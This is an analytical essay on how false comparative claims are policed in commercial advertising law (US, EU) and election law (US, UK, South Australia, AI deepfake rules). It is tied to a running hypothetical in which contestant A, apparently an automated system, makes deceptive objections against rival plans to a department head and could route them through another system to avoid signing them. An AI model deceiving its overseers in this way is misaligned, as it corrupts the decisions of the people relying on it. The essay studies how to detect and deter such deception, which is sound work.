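Voters seem to make a similar distinction between kinds of criticism. Kim Fridkin Kahn and Patrick Kenney argued in 1999 that strongly interested people vote whatever the tone of the campaign. Independents and people with little interest in politics are more sensitive to it, according to The Wilson Quarterly's summary. Useful criticism makes them more likely to vote, and unsubstantiated or unjustified attacks make them more likely to stay home. Freedman, who later directed a study of voters at the University of Virginia, concluded that the debate over negative ads should concentrate on fairness, according to Newswise's *Study Shows Voters Reject Unfair Campaign Attack Advertisements*

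Rudeness may cause a separate loss of trust. The Polarization Research Lab concludes that negative campaigning reduces trust in government, and cites Goovaerts and Marien (2020) as recent support. But that study is about uncivil communication, so it does not show that polite criticism reduces trust. The lab also cites James Gibson's 2008 work as evidence that negative campaigns can sometimes make voters question the legitimacy of institutions.

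The evidence suggests that negative campaigns overall lower trust slightly, by around .07 of a standard deviation, and do not consistently lower turnout. Even that small loss of trust may not come from criticism as such, because the pooled studies covered unfair and uncivil attacks along with fair ones. The best evidence that distrust spreads to uninvolved companies concerns exposed deception, but it comes from advertising experiments, not from contests in which rivals criticize each other. Fair, polite objections would plausibly do less harm than the average attack ad. Kahn and Kenney's result supports this for turnout, though not directly for trust.

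Exposing a false attack may itself lower trust. In Ansolabehere and Iyengar's ad-watch experiments, CNN reports replayed a campaign commercial and labeled its errors "FALSE" or "MISLEADING" in red capital letters. Among independents, 29% of those who saw one of these reports had high confidence in government, compared with 38% of those who saw an unrelated story. Republicans and Democrats showed no significant change in political efficacy. The control group saw neither the commercial nor the correction, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but the correction did not keep independents' confidence from falling.

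An LSE blog post based on Darke's later research with Jaideep Sengupta and another colleague recommends encouraging impartial skepticism, in which people try to find out whether a claim is true, instead of defensive skepticism, in which they reject advertising altogether. The post also warns that forcing companies to correct misleading ads can have side effects.

If an engineer screens objections before the department head reads them, silently discarding A's false objection would protect the head's trust in B and C. But it would also keep the head from learning that A had tried to deceive the city, so the head might believe A's later claims, including those about its own pumps.

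## How commercial law polices false claims about competitors

An engineer can check A's objection first, but ads reach the public with little screening apart from some review by television networks and publishers. A competitor usually has to notice the claim once it appears, then complain or sue while the ad is still running.

In July 2026 the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk sued its American competitor Eli Lilly over ads for weight-loss drugs. One ad cites a study in which people lost an average of 50 pounds on Lilly's Zepbound and 33 on Novo's Wegovy (MediaPost, *Novo Sues Lilly For Allegedly False GLP-1 Advertising*, 2026). Novo objects that Lilly's ads rely on outdated comparisons with lower doses of Wegovy than patients can now get (Claims Journal, *Novo Nordisk Sues Eli Lilly in US Over Obesity Drug Ads*, 2026). An accurate figure can still be the wrong one to compare. In October the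 court refused to temporarily block the ads (Claims Journal, *Novo Nordisk Loses Court Ruling Over Eli Lilly Obesity Drug Ads*, 2026).

### Statements about someone else's product

American companies usually bring such cases under section 43(a)(1)(B) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law of 1946. It makes a company liable if its advertising misrepresents the nature, characteristics, qualities or geographic origin of its own or another person's goods, services or commercial activities. The judges in the Fifth Circuit's *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc* (2000) list what the company that sues has to prove:

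1. The advertiser made a false or misleading statement of fact about a product.
2. The statement deceived a substantial share of potential customers, or could have.
3. The deception is material, meaning that it is likely to influence what people buy.
4. The product is in interstate commerce.
5. The statement has injured the company that sues, or is likely to.

The plaintiff must prove all of these elements to win. Intent is not one of them, so an advertiser who sincerely believed a false claim can still be liable.

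Congress added the words about another person's goods in the Trademark Law Revision Act of 1988, which took effect in November 1989. Keller (1996) explains in *It Keeps Going and Going and Going* that when Congress passed the original section in 1946, it was mainly concerned with false labels of geographic origin. A court first applied the section to false advertising in 1954, in a case about a retailer who advertised a picture of another company's dress and sold an inferior one. In 1969 a federal appeals court ruled that the section covered only what a company said about its own products, and some courts still followed that rule in 1988. Under that rule, B could sue A for falsely advertising that A's pumps work in any drought, but not for falsely advertising that B's pumps fail in one. The 1988 act abolished this distinction.

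A company that could not use the Lanham Act could still sue for trade libel, an older tort that judges developed for false statements about a business's goods. Such suits are hard to win. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, requires the plaintiff to show that the statement was false, that the speaker knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth, and that it caused a financial loss. Courts generally want the plaintiff to identify the loss, for instance by naming customers who left. B could probably identify its loss easily, since there is only one contract, but it would struggle to prove what A knew, which the Lanham Act does not require.

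Misled customers can't sue under the section (Beebe, 2019, *Trademark Law*). A version of the 1988 bill would have let them, but the House and Senate removed that language in a compromise. This leaves enforcement to companies that false claims could harm. If every company in a market exaggerates in the same way, none of them has much reason to sue the others.

### What viewers took from the Anacin commercial

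When an ad is literally false, a court can stop it without asking how anyone understood it. Courts also treat an ad as literally false if its words necessarily imply something untrue. Keller's example is a home pregnancy test whose maker advertised results "in as fast as" ten minutes. A woman who was not pregnant had to wait 30 minutes to be sure, and only half of pregnant women who tested on the earliest recommended day got a positive result within ten minutes. The court ruled that the company was falsely claiming to sell a ten-minute test.

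Implied falsity is harder to prove because the words may be true. In the summer of 1976 Tylenol overtook Anacin, a brand of aspirin with caffeine, as the best-selling painkiller in American stores. That November Anacin's maker, American Home Products, began airing a commercial in which a spokesman said that Anacin, unlike Tylenol and other brands, reduces the inflammation that often comes with pain. He did not say that Anacin relieves pain better, but Tylenol's maker, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary McNeil, argued that viewers would think he had.

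In *American Home Products Corp. v. Johnson & Johnson* (1978), the Second Circuit decided that when an ad is ambiguous or literally true, whether it misleads depends on the message the audience receives. Judges cannot settle the question by reading the script, and a judge's own reaction is "at best not determinative and at worst irrelevant".

The most damaging evidence came from American Home Products, which had hired a research company to show the commercial to 250 selected viewers. Of the viewers who recalled anything about relief from symptoms, 74% mentioned pain. Nobody brought up inflammation until the interviewers asked. Another 20% mentioned headaches, even though the spokesman had introduced his list with "for pain other than headache". An internal memo concluded that viewers might not need to understand the part about inflammation, because the word makes people think of pain.

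The trial judge then ruled that the message was false, because most of the studies indicated that the two drugs relieve pain equally well at ordinary doses. His order, which the appeals court upheld, let American Home Products keep advertising about inflammation as long as it did not imply that Anacin relieves pain better.

Relying on surveys also hurt McNeil. It had complained that a magazine version of the ad implied that Anacin works faster than Tylenol and does not harm the stomach. The appeals judges admitted they read the ad that way themselves, but McNeil lost on both points. Only three of 43 women surveyed reported the stomach claim, and the survey results on speed conflicted. About a third of the people tested on the magazine ad thought it claimed faster relief, compared with 1% of those who saw the commercial.

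These surveys were crude. In one, interviewers telephoned people about a day after the commercial aired, so the answers depended on memory and attention as well as the message. Researchers now often show a second group an altered ad without the disputed claim. If 30% of people who see the real ad think that Anacin relieves pain better, and 18% of people who see the altered ad think so, the claim accounts for only 12 percentage points. Courts have no single threshold for how many people must be misled. Keller would also like courts to give more weight to other evidence, including whether the advertiser intended to mislead.

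Suppose again that A truthfully writes that B's pumps will shut down if the water falls below five meters, without mentioning that its own would too. B's complaint would be much like McNeil's, but the city wouldn't need a survey, because only the department head's understanding matters. It could ask the head which of the three plans would keep working below five meters. If the head names A's and C's, A's objection has misled the head.

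### When a company cites tests

The Anacin judge found no reliable evidence that the drug reduces inflammation in the conditions the ads listed, but McNeil had not proved the claim false. Because the company that sues has the burden of proof, he did not forbid the claim on its own.

An advertiser that cites evidence gives up some of this protection. In November 1991 Quaker State began airing a commercial in which a narrator said that "tests prove" its motor oil protects engines better at start-up than other leading brands. The supplier of an additive in the oil had run two sets of tests. In 1987 it found that Quaker State's oil reached distant engine parts up to 100 seconds sooner than a generic oil, but after 64 starts it found no significant difference in the metal debris from engine wear. In 1991 it tested the oil against four competitors in a very cold engine, measuring how long each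 oil took to arrive but not how much the engine wore. Quaker State's oil took 345 seconds and the others took between 430 and 510.

Quaker State's expert argued that oil that arrives sooner must protect better. Castrol, a competitor in the commercial, called three experts who testified that oil left over from the last drive keeps the parts lubricated until any of the new oils arrives, so the difference in speed doesn't matter. The trial judge believed them. Quaker State had partly funded its expert's research, and he had reached his conclusion before hearing about the 1987 results.

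In *Castrol, Inc. v. Quaker State Corporation* (1992), the Second Circuit explained that what the plaintiff must prove depends on how the advertiser words its claim. If an advertiser says only that its product is better, a competitor has to prove that the product is equal or worse. If the advertiser says that tests prove its product is better, the competitor only has to show that the tests don't prove it. Castrol proved both, because the 1987 tests had checked for a reduction in wear and did not find one. The court could therefore forbid the claim of better protection with or without the words "tests prove".

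This rule gives advertisers a reason to stop mentioning their evidence. Shortly after Castrol sued, Quaker State changed "tests prove" to "at start up" in the on-screen text, but the narrator still said "tests prove". If Quaker State had dropped the phrase from the narration too, Castrol would have faced the harder task, and viewers would still have heard that Quaker State's oil protects better.

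The city would create the same incentive if it copied the rule. B can win by finding a mistake in the simulation if A attaches one to its drought objection, but if A attaches nothing, B has to prove that its pumps will survive a drought. The city could avoid this by considering only objections that come with evidence.

### Better pizza

Some claims are too vague to disprove. Papa John's adopted the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." in 1995, and Pizza Hut sued over it in 1998. The Fifth Circuit held that the slogan by itself was puffery. It quoted a legal treatise that calls puffery a seller's privilege "to lie his head off, so long as he says nothing specific", and defined the term as either a boast that no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on or a claim of superiority so vague that it is only an opinion.

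But Papa John's also made specific claims in its ads. It said that it made its sauce from fresh tomatoes and its dough with filtered water, while Pizza Hut used tomato paste and the biggest chain used tap water. Pizza Hut admitted all of this but argued that none of it made the pizza any better. Its expert testified that people said they preferred fresh dough to frozen but could not tell the two apart in taste tests. The jury found the ads misleading. The appeals court accepted that finding and added that the slogan became a statement of fact when it came at the end of such an ad, because viewers now had specific reasons to think the ingredients were better.

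Pizza Hut still lost on appeal because it had no evidence that the claims mattered to people choosing a pizza, and the trial court had refused Papa John's request to ask the jury whether they did. Pizza Hut needed that evidence because the ads were only misleading; if they had been literally false, the court would have assumed that they deceived people. The appeals court threw out the whole judgment, including about $468,000 for the cost of Pizza Hut's corrective advertising.

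The puffery rule assumes that buyers ignore vague boasts, and courts often apply it without a survey. This is odd given that the judges in the Anacin case distrusted their own impressions. In the Papa John's case, the jurors found the slogan likely to deceive people, but the appeals judges overruled them.

### Regulators and the industry's own referee

The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against false comparisons, on behalf of the public. In 1979 it was at least as worried about industry codes that suppressed true ones. Many codes prohibited "disparagement" or "unfairly attacking" a competitor, and the FTC warned that it might challenge any that restrained truthful comparisons. It had taken the same position in an early 1960s case, when it removed the words "or otherwise" from a proposed order because they would have stopped a company from honestly describing its product's advantages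 over a competitor's.

Some in the industry feared that attacks would reduce trust in all advertising, and according to EBSCO, the president of the Council of Better Business Bureaus had publicly criticized comparative advertising for this reason. The commission nevertheless told self-regulators not to demand stronger evidence for comparisons than for other claims.

Under the Federal Trade Commission's substantiation doctrine, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before publishing it. A company that guesses and turns out to be right has still broken the rule. In a lawsuit between competitors, the same guess would be treated as a true statement, even though the company had no evidence when it made the claim.

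The industry's National Advertising Division, part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, applies a similar standard and asks advertisers to show support for their claims. Companies, consumers and other organizations can file challenges, and the division starts 20–25% of its cases from its own monitoring, according to BBB National Programs. It decides simple, single-issue cases in 20 business days. Standard cases take 20 business days after the final meeting, and complex ones take 30. Either side can appeal to a five-member panel.

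The fast-track procedure is growing but still small. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025) reports that completed fast-track cases rose 40% in a year and that the average case finished 20% faster. Citeline's *National Advertising Division* reports 21 fast-track reviews in 2024 by November. BBB National Programs' *Annual Report National Advertising Division 2025* (2026) reports that in 2025 the division received many challenges about treatments for serious medical conditions, and that big and small brands challenged each other.

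The division can't force advertisers to follow its decisions, but it can refer those that refuse to the Federal Trade Commission. It has long reported that more than 90% of advertisers comply. That figure counts companies that agreed to follow a recommendation, so it doesn't measure how many people had already believed the ads or how many false claims nobody challenged. Both McNeil and Pizza Hut complained to the division before going to court, and neither got what it wanted.

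### The European conditions

American law allows companies to compare products by default, but punishes false or misleading comparisons. The European Union permits a comparison only if it meets all the conditions in Article 4 of Directive 2006/114/EC. The directive covers any advertising that identifies a competitor or its products, even by implication.

The comparison must not mislead. It must be between products that meet the same needs or serve the same purpose, and it must objectively compare at least one material, relevant, verifiable and representative feature, which may be price. The advertiser also must not discredit or denigrate a competitor's products, trademarks, activities or circumstances. The other conditions mostly protect reputations and brands. An advertiser may not take unfair advantage of a competitor's reputation, present its product as an imitation of a trademarked one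 or confuse people about which company is which. A product with a protected designation of origin, such as champagne, may be compared only with others that share the designation.

The European requirement that compared features be representative addresses a problem that American courts leave to evidence about consumers. A's claim that B's pumps cost $1 million more to buy concerns a material, relevant and verifiable feature. But A's pumps cost $5 million more to buy and run over 20 years, so choosing by purchase price would lead to the wrong plan. A European court could plausibly reject the comparison as unrepresentative or misleading, while an American court would probably ask B for evidence of what buyers had inferred from it.

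The leading ruling on verifiability is *Lidl Belgium v Colruyt* (2006), which the EU's Court of Justice decided under an earlier directive with the same condition. The Belgian supermarket chain Colruyt had written to its customers that a family spending €100 a week in its stores saved between €155 and €293 in 2003 compared with shopping at discounters or wholesalers such as Lidl. Lidl objected that readers could not check the claim. The court ruled that Colruyt did not have to list every product and price, but that an advertiser who leaves out these details must tell readers where and how they can easily check them, or have them checked if they lack the expertise.

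The department head is such a reader. If A based its objection on a simulation of the reservoir, this rule would require A to tell the head where to find the simulation and to enable an engineer to check it.

In *HUK-COBURG v Check24* (2025), the court considered who has to follow these rules. Check24 runs a German website that grades insurance policies, and the insurer HUK-COBURG argued that the grades were unlawful comparative advertising. The court ruled that a comparison service is not comparative advertising if its operator does not compete with the companies it compares. The equivalent in the pump contest would be special rules that applied to A's criticism of B but not to a separate critic with no plan of its own. In Europe, other laws on misleading commercial practices may still apply to a comparison site, and the separate critic would also need some rule against false objections.

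### Who has to prove what, and how fast

The directive lets courts and authorities require an advertiser to prove its factual claims when appropriate. For comparative advertising, the advertiser must supply the evidence quickly. If it doesn't, or the evidence is insufficient, the court may treat the claim as inaccurate. Under such a rule, American Home Products, not McNeil, could have lost for lack of reliable evidence about inflammation.

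| | US lawsuit between competitors | National Advertising Division | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | A company whose business the claim is likely to harm | Any company, consumer or organization | Anyone with a legitimate interest under national law |
| Who needs evidence | The company that sues | The advertiser | The advertiser, if the court or authority demands it |
| How fast a false claim stops | About three months in Castrol's case, nine in McNeil's | 20 business days on the fast track, if the advertiser complies | Varies by country, but each must offer an accelerated procedure |
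| True but denigrating claims | Lawful unless misleading | Acceptable if accurate and narrowly worded | Can be unlawful |

Castrol won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops an ad before a full trial, three months after it sued. A company asking for one normally has to show that waiting would cause it harm that money can't repair. In Castrol's case the court presumed such harm because the ad named a competitor and was probably literally false. Congress wrote a similar presumption into the law in 2020, though defendants can rebut it. McNeil did not get a preliminary injunction, so it had to wait for the Southern District of New York's decision in *American Home Prod. Corp. v. Johnson and Johnson* (1977), which came almost nine months after the commercial first aired.

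Even three months may be too long. An advertising campaign can be over by then, and the department head could have signed a contract.

The two systems differ most in principle in the last row of the table. In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled, in *Pippig Augenoptik v Hartlauer*, that comparing prices does not in itself discredit the more expensive company. The directive therefore permits some true but unflattering claims, though the advertiser's tone and wording can matter. Some national laws go further. In 2019 France's Court of Cassation held that spreading information that discredits another company's product is unlawful unless the information concerns a matter of general interest, has a sufficient factual basis and is expressed with some restraint.

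A's drought warning would probably pass the French test if A could support it and worded it politely. If A wrote that only a fool would buy B's pumps, that might fail in France, while an American court would probably treat the insult as an opinion. The European approach could prevent some of the distrust that rude criticism seems to cause. But it also makes reporting a real flaw riskier, because a critic whose facts are right can still be punished for the wording.

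### Whether lawsuits change what advertisers say

Lawsuits clearly change particular ads. American Home Products had to stop implying that Anacin relieved pain better, and Quaker State started editing its commercial before the judge had ruled. Complaints outside court can work too. After McNeil protested to the television networks, CBS and NBC kept showing the Anacin commercial, but ABC insisted on a version saying that the other brands "do nothing for inflammation", which made it clearer what Anacin was claiming to do better.

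It is much harder to show that the threat of a lawsuit makes advertisers more accurate in general. Judges noticed more lawsuits, but the ads seemed to be causing them. In *Procter Gamble Company v. Chesebrough-Pond's Inc*, Mansfield (1984) blamed national comparative commercials for the growing number of cases between competitors.

The painkiller companies kept fighting after the Anacin ruling. In 1987 American Home Products, which by then also sold Advil, was back in court against Johnson & Johnson. In *American Home Products Corp. v. Johnson & Johnson*, the trial judge, Conner (1987), called the case a battle in "an endless war" and remarked that small nations had fought for their survival with fewer resources. A year later the appeals judge Kaufman wrote that the companies' competition had moved from store shelves to the courtroom. In the early 2000s, most of Advil's advertising money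 still went to comparisons.

Decades of litigation did not stop these companies from attacking each other. It may have made their attacks more accurate, which would be better than stopping them, but we can't tell that from the number of attacks. Researchers would have to check how accurate the claims were before and after a change in enforcement, or in similar markets with different rules.

### Suing an accurate critic

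Companies can also use these laws against competitors who are telling the truth. In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers, and the winner of a Lanham Act case can recover its fees only in exceptional cases. Suppose an accurate comparison would earn A $300,000, there is a 40% chance that B would sue, and defending would cost A $1 million. The expected legal cost is $400,000, so A will keep quiet even if it is certain to win. A liar would face the same legal bill plus possible damages. Only the damages deter false claims more than true ones, so raising the cost of going to court is a poor way to meet the deterrence condition.

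Court orders can also be too broad. The trial court in the pizza case permanently forbade Papa John's to use "better" to describe its pizza or ingredients, although by the appeals court's generous count the slogan had appeared in only 31 potentially misleading ads out of 278. Papa John's got the order suspended within weeks but did not win the case until September 2000, 25 months after Pizza Hut sued. The restrictions on Bud Light's corn syrup ads lasted until the appeal.

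Quaker State asked the appeals court to let it advertise better protection if new tests supported the claim. The judges refused to write that exception into the order and told the company to come back to court if it had such tests. An order like this blocks a false claim, but it also means that a company needs a judge's permission to make the claim if it later turns out to be true.

We can't tell from these cases how often the fear of a lawsuit suppresses an accurate comparison, because an ad that never runs leaves no court record. American law protects critics by requiring plaintiffs to prove falsity or deception, and Novo's failure to block Lilly's ads shows that judges do not stop a comparison merely because its target objects. An advertiser's loss in court is also weak evidence that its claim was false. Nikolaidis (2026) points out in *Literally False or Merely Misleading* that a false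 advertising verdict only settles whether the party with the burden of proof met it, using the evidence that party chose to present.

The European rule on evidence would catch more unsupported claims, but it would also let B harass A more easily, because B could demand proof without having much of its own. That might matter less in the pump contest than in court. If A has to submit its evidence along with the objection, B's challenge creates little extra work for A, and the engineer can start checking it before the department head chooses.

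## How election law treats false attacks

Novo Nordisk could sue over Eli Lilly's weight-loss ads, but Michael Dukakis had no comparable remedy against *Harbor* because the Lanham Act covers only commercial advertising. The Federal Trade Commission also does not require campaigns to hold evidence for their claims. Australia's consumer law similarly forbids misleading conduct "in trade or commerce". *Truth in Political Advertising Interim Report 4* (Susan McKinnon Foundation, 2024) cites a 1990 decision, under a similar provision, that a politician's campaign statements are not made in trade or commerce.

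In the United States the distinction is constitutional. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising, so a judge can order a company to stop it. Campaign speech gets the strongest protection there is. Television stations can't fill the gap. ABC made Anacin's maker change its commercial, but federal law forbids a station to censor a candidate's ad. (A station may still refuse ads from outside groups.)

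### What a defamed candidate has to prove

A candidate can sue for defamation, but the Supreme Court made such cases very hard to win in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. had bought a full-page newspaper ad accusing the police in Montgomery, Alabama, of mistreating civil rights protesters. The ad contained errors, including a claim that the police had arrested King seven times, when they had arrested him four times. The city commissioner in charge of the police sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000.

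The court threw out the award. It held that a public official suing over a false statement about official conduct must prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Spite is irrelevant to this test. Later rulings applied the test to candidates. In a 1968 case about a candidate's televised speech, the court added that failing to investigate is not reckless in itself, and that the speaker must have had serious doubts about whether the statement was true.

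Election law is nearly the reverse of the substantiation rule for companies, since a campaign that airs an unchecked guess may have a defense even if the guess is wrong. This gives a campaign some reason not to check an attack it suspects might be false.

*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) also made it harder for a state to punish false statements itself instead of waiting for a candidate to sue. The Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor, as Xavier Alvarez had done. Governments can still punish lies that cause a recognized legal harm, such as fraud and defamation, but a statement does not lose all constitutional protection merely because it is false.

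### Ohio's ban on false campaign statements

*Alvarez* cast doubt on laws like Ohio's, which prohibited false statements about a candidate in campaign materials if the speaker knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The law already used the *Sullivan* test, and a federal appeals court had upheld an earlier version of it in 1991.

In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, accused Congressman Steven Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the Ohio Elections Commission, and a panel found probable cause. The full commission would have held a hearing next, and a prosecutor could then have taken the case to court, where a first offender faced up to six months in prison or a $5,000 fine. But Driehaus lost the election and withdrew his complaint.

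The group had already sued, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that its challenge could proceed (SCOTUSblog, *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*). Two years later the Sixth Circuit struck down the law. The court accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections but found that the law was not narrowly tailored to that interest (Cole, 2016, *Susan B. Anthony List, et al. v. Driehaus, et al*).

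The first problem was timing. Some complaints could stay pending for six months, and even an expedited one might not be resolved in time to correct a lie before the vote. Yet voters could take an early finding of probable cause as an official verdict, which could hurt an honest speaker. Ohio's own attorney general, Mike DeWine, had made this criticism to the Supreme Court.

The second problem was frivolous complaints. Anybody could file one, including an opponent, and the commission could not screen them out before the first hearing. DeWine had warned that campaigns timed their complaints to cause the most disruption in the last days before an election. The commission could make someone who filed a frivolous complaint pay costs, but only after the accused had been through a hearing.

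Cole also objects that the law covered trivial falsehoods, such as a lie about a candidate's shoe size, and that it applied to companies that carry the messages. A billboard company refused to post the group's accusation after Driehaus's lawyer threatened legal action.

Judge Timothy Black raised a broader objection in the 2014 trial court ruling, *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus et al*. He wrote that there is sometimes no clear way to tell whether a political statement is a lie, and that a government "deciding what is political truth" might persecute its critics. The accusation against Driehaus illustrates the first point, since its truth depended partly on whether a subsidy for an insurance plan counts as paying for everything the plan covers.

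A legislature could answer most of the appeals court's complaints by adding screening, a deadline and a requirement that the falsehood matter. No such change would satisfy Black, because the government would still decide what is false. American courts have struck down similar laws in Massachusetts and Minnesota. In the Ohio case, the parties agreed on $1.3 million in attorney's fees, according to the Federal Judicial Center, and Driehaus's defamation claim failed.

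### The rerun in Oldham

Britain bans a narrower class of statements and punishes them more severely. Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 prohibits false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct that are made to affect the election result. The accused has a defence if he can show that he believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to, whereas in American law the target has to prove what the speaker knew.

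In May 2010 Phil Woolas, a Labour member of Parliament and former immigration minister, kept his seat in Oldham East and Saddleworth by 103 votes. His leaflets had suggested that his Liberal Democrat opponent, Elwyn Watkins, was courting Muslim extremists who advocated violence. Watkins challenged the result, and that November a special court of two judges found that Woolas had made false statements without reasonable grounds for believing them. The court voided the election, and Woolas was barred from the House of Commons for three years.

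The High Court upheld the result but rejected one of the findings, which concerned a claim that Watkins had broken a promise to live in the constituency. The court considered the claim an attack on his political position, not his personal character. This distinction keeps judges out of most political arguments, but leaves unregulated many of the claims that matter most to voters. Under section 106, A could say anything about B's pumps as long as it did not accuse B of dishonesty.

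Oldham voted again in January 2011, eight months after the first election, and Watkins lost again, this time to a different Labour candidate. Before this case, no court had removed a member of Parliament on this ground for 99 years. That may mean that British candidates rarely lie about each other's character, or that few losing candidates want to pay for a lawsuit.

### South Australia's referee

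South Australia regulates claims about policy as well. Section 113 of its Electoral Act 1985 makes it an offense to publish an electoral advertisement containing a purported statement of fact that is "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent". The maximum fine is 5,000 Australian dollars for a person and 25,000 for an organization. The electoral commissioner, who also runs the election, can ask the advertiser to withdraw the ad and publish a retraction. If the advertiser refuses, the commissioner can go to court.

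*South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn’t everyone else?* (Farrell, 2026) gives an example from the 2022 election. Labor advertised that ambulance "ramping", in which patients wait in ambulances outside full hospitals, was worse than ever. But ambulances had spent 1,522 hours waiting that February, down from 2,868 the previous October. The commissioner ordered a retraction.

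Few complaints end that way. The state's electoral commission, ECSA, received 117 allegations of misleading advertising in 2022 and lists the outcomes in *Chapter 6*.

| Outcome | Allegations |
|---|---|
| No breach | 83 |
| Request to stop publishing | 11 |
| Too little evidence to assess | 10 |
| Request for a retraction | 9 |
| Request for another remedy | 2 |
| Warning | 2 |
| Prosecution | 0 |

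The commissioner acted on 24 of the 117, or about a fifth. The other ads may still have been inaccurate. An ad breaks the law only if it is both inaccurate and misleading, so a true but misleading ad does not break it. ECSA also says the law does not cover opinions and predictions, because nobody can prove them. That would exclude A's claim that B's plan will fail in a drought, and much other criticism of a plan. The law would still cover a claim about the depth of B's intake.

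Complaints rose from 40 in 1997 to 117 in 2022, though not steadily, and in 2018 the commission changed how it counted them. The commissioner blames social media for the growth. Former party officials and others told the Susan McKinnon Foundation that both main parties now file complaints to tie up their opponents, the abuse that worried the Sixth Circuit. They had not noticed this before about 2010.

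Parties also advertise the rulings they win. On the eve of a by-election in November 2024, the Premier of South Australia (2024) announced that the "independent umpire" had ruled that the opposition's central claim, a 30% rise in state fees, was "a lie". Section 113 does not require proof of intent to deceive, so a breach doesn't establish that anyone lied. A former premier complained that minor breaches get the same publicity as enormous ones.

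Retractions can also be slow. On polling day the commissioner may give a party two hours to respond, but in 2022 arguments over wording delayed some retractions by several days. In the 2024 Dunstan by-election, the Liberal Party posted a retraction of a claim about a "GP patient tax" less than an hour before the polls closed, according to AAP's *Utterly remarkable intervention on eve of by-election*. Most people had presumably voted by then.

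Even so, the politicians and party officials interviewed in South Australia mostly like the law. A former premier said that Labor's head office would not approve an ad without a file of evidence. One party claimed to have pulled material worth hundreds of thousands of dollars over a single word or sentence. The fine is small and prosecutions are very rare, so the fine can't explain this caution. The former premier said the real deterrent was losing a day of a four-week campaign to bad headlines.

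All the South Australians interviewed also denied that the law discourages legitimate speech. But they are insiders describing their own conduct, and nobody has measured whether the state's ads are more accurate than ads elsewhere. Dee Madigan, who has written hundreds of political ads, said that her South Australian ones were no different from the rest. Her account supports the claim that the law does not suppress speech, but counts against the claim that the law has transformed campaigning.

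Evidence from the Australian Capital Territory is also mixed. The territory held its first election under a similar law in October 2024, and Ng reports in *Submission to the Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election* that parties did not change how they checked their ads. Interviewees complained that a misleading ad had run on prime-time television while the retraction appeared on social media.

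### Ads made with AI

AI can now produce convincing video of a candidate saying something they never said. According to Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, the United States had no federal rules on AI in elections before the midterms, and state laws had little in common.

California passed two of the best-known laws in 2024. AB 2839 banned deceptive AI-made content in political communications for 120 days before an election, and AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove such content. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr. Reagan, challenged both laws. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Elon Musk's company X joined the litigation.

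The first law barely took effect. In October 2024 the judge issued a preliminary injunction against it, explaining in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that California had not chosen the least restrictive way to protect its elections. He issued the final ruling against the law in the same case in August 2025 (Mendez, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that the dangers of deepfakes "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat".

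The same judge rejected the platform law that month for a different reason: a federal statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by the challengers' lawyers.

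Montana's law prohibits campaigns from using AI to misrepresent a candidate's position. It also requires disclaimers on negative ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). On September 16, 2026, about seven weeks before the election, a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing the law against one political committee and Dan Bartel, the former legislator who coordinates its advertising. They had reason to expect enforcement because the state had acted on complaints during the primary, Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*.

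Before its March 2026 election, South Australia banned AI-generated ads that show a real person doing something the person did not do, unless that person consents in writing. Other AI-generated ads must carry a label. The commissioner can enforce the ban without deciding whether a political claim is true, because the ban depends only on whether the event happened and whether the person agreed. But according to ECSA's *Candidate Briefing Session (Townhall)* (2026), the rules apply only to content "generated wholly by artificial intelligence", so an altered recording of a real speech might not be covered.

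### "I approve this message"

In 2002, Congress required candidates for federal office to appear or speak in their own television and radio ads and say that they approved them. This rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether an ad is true. Supporters hoped that candidates would be embarrassed to put their names to nasty attacks, so the rule was essentially an attempt to increase the backlash effect.

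The rule did not stop the growth of attacks. It first applied to a presidential election in 2004, and attacks still dominated presidential ads in 2008, by Geer's count. Attacks might have grown even faster without the rule, but there is also evidence that the endorsement can help an attacker. Minah Jung and Clayton Critcher (2018), in *How Encouraging Niceness Can Incentivize Nastiness*, found in experiments that people thought better of a candidate whose attack on an opponent's policies included the endorsement. The endorsement seemed to make such attacks more credible.

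Attack ads can also avoid the rule if an outside group runs them. The group has to identify itself, but no candidate has to endorse the ad. An outside group ran the Swift Boat commercials, and outside spending grew much more after the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in Citizens United.

The rule probably helped shift attacks from candidates to outside groups, but these groups were already running attack ads in 1988, when one of them made the Willie Horton commercial against Dukakis. The 2010 decision is a more obvious cause of the later growth. In the pump contest, A could similarly avoid a requirement to sign its objections if it could get another system to make them.

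### Deadlines, refunds and referees

Elections have a fixed deadline. The Anacin ruling was slow, but people were still buying painkillers when it came. A false attack on a candidate only has to last until the polls close, and the attacker can choose when to start it. Early voting makes this worse because some people vote before the commissioner has received a complaint.

False attacks are also harder to remedy in elections than in advertising. Someone who buys the wrong painkiller can buy another next month, and a court can make the advertiser pay a competitor for lost sales. But damages can't give a defeated candidate the office or let voters choose again. Oldham's second election came closest to undoing the harm, though the constituency still went months without an elected representative. Judges are understandably reluctant to void elections, so they use the strongest remedy least often.

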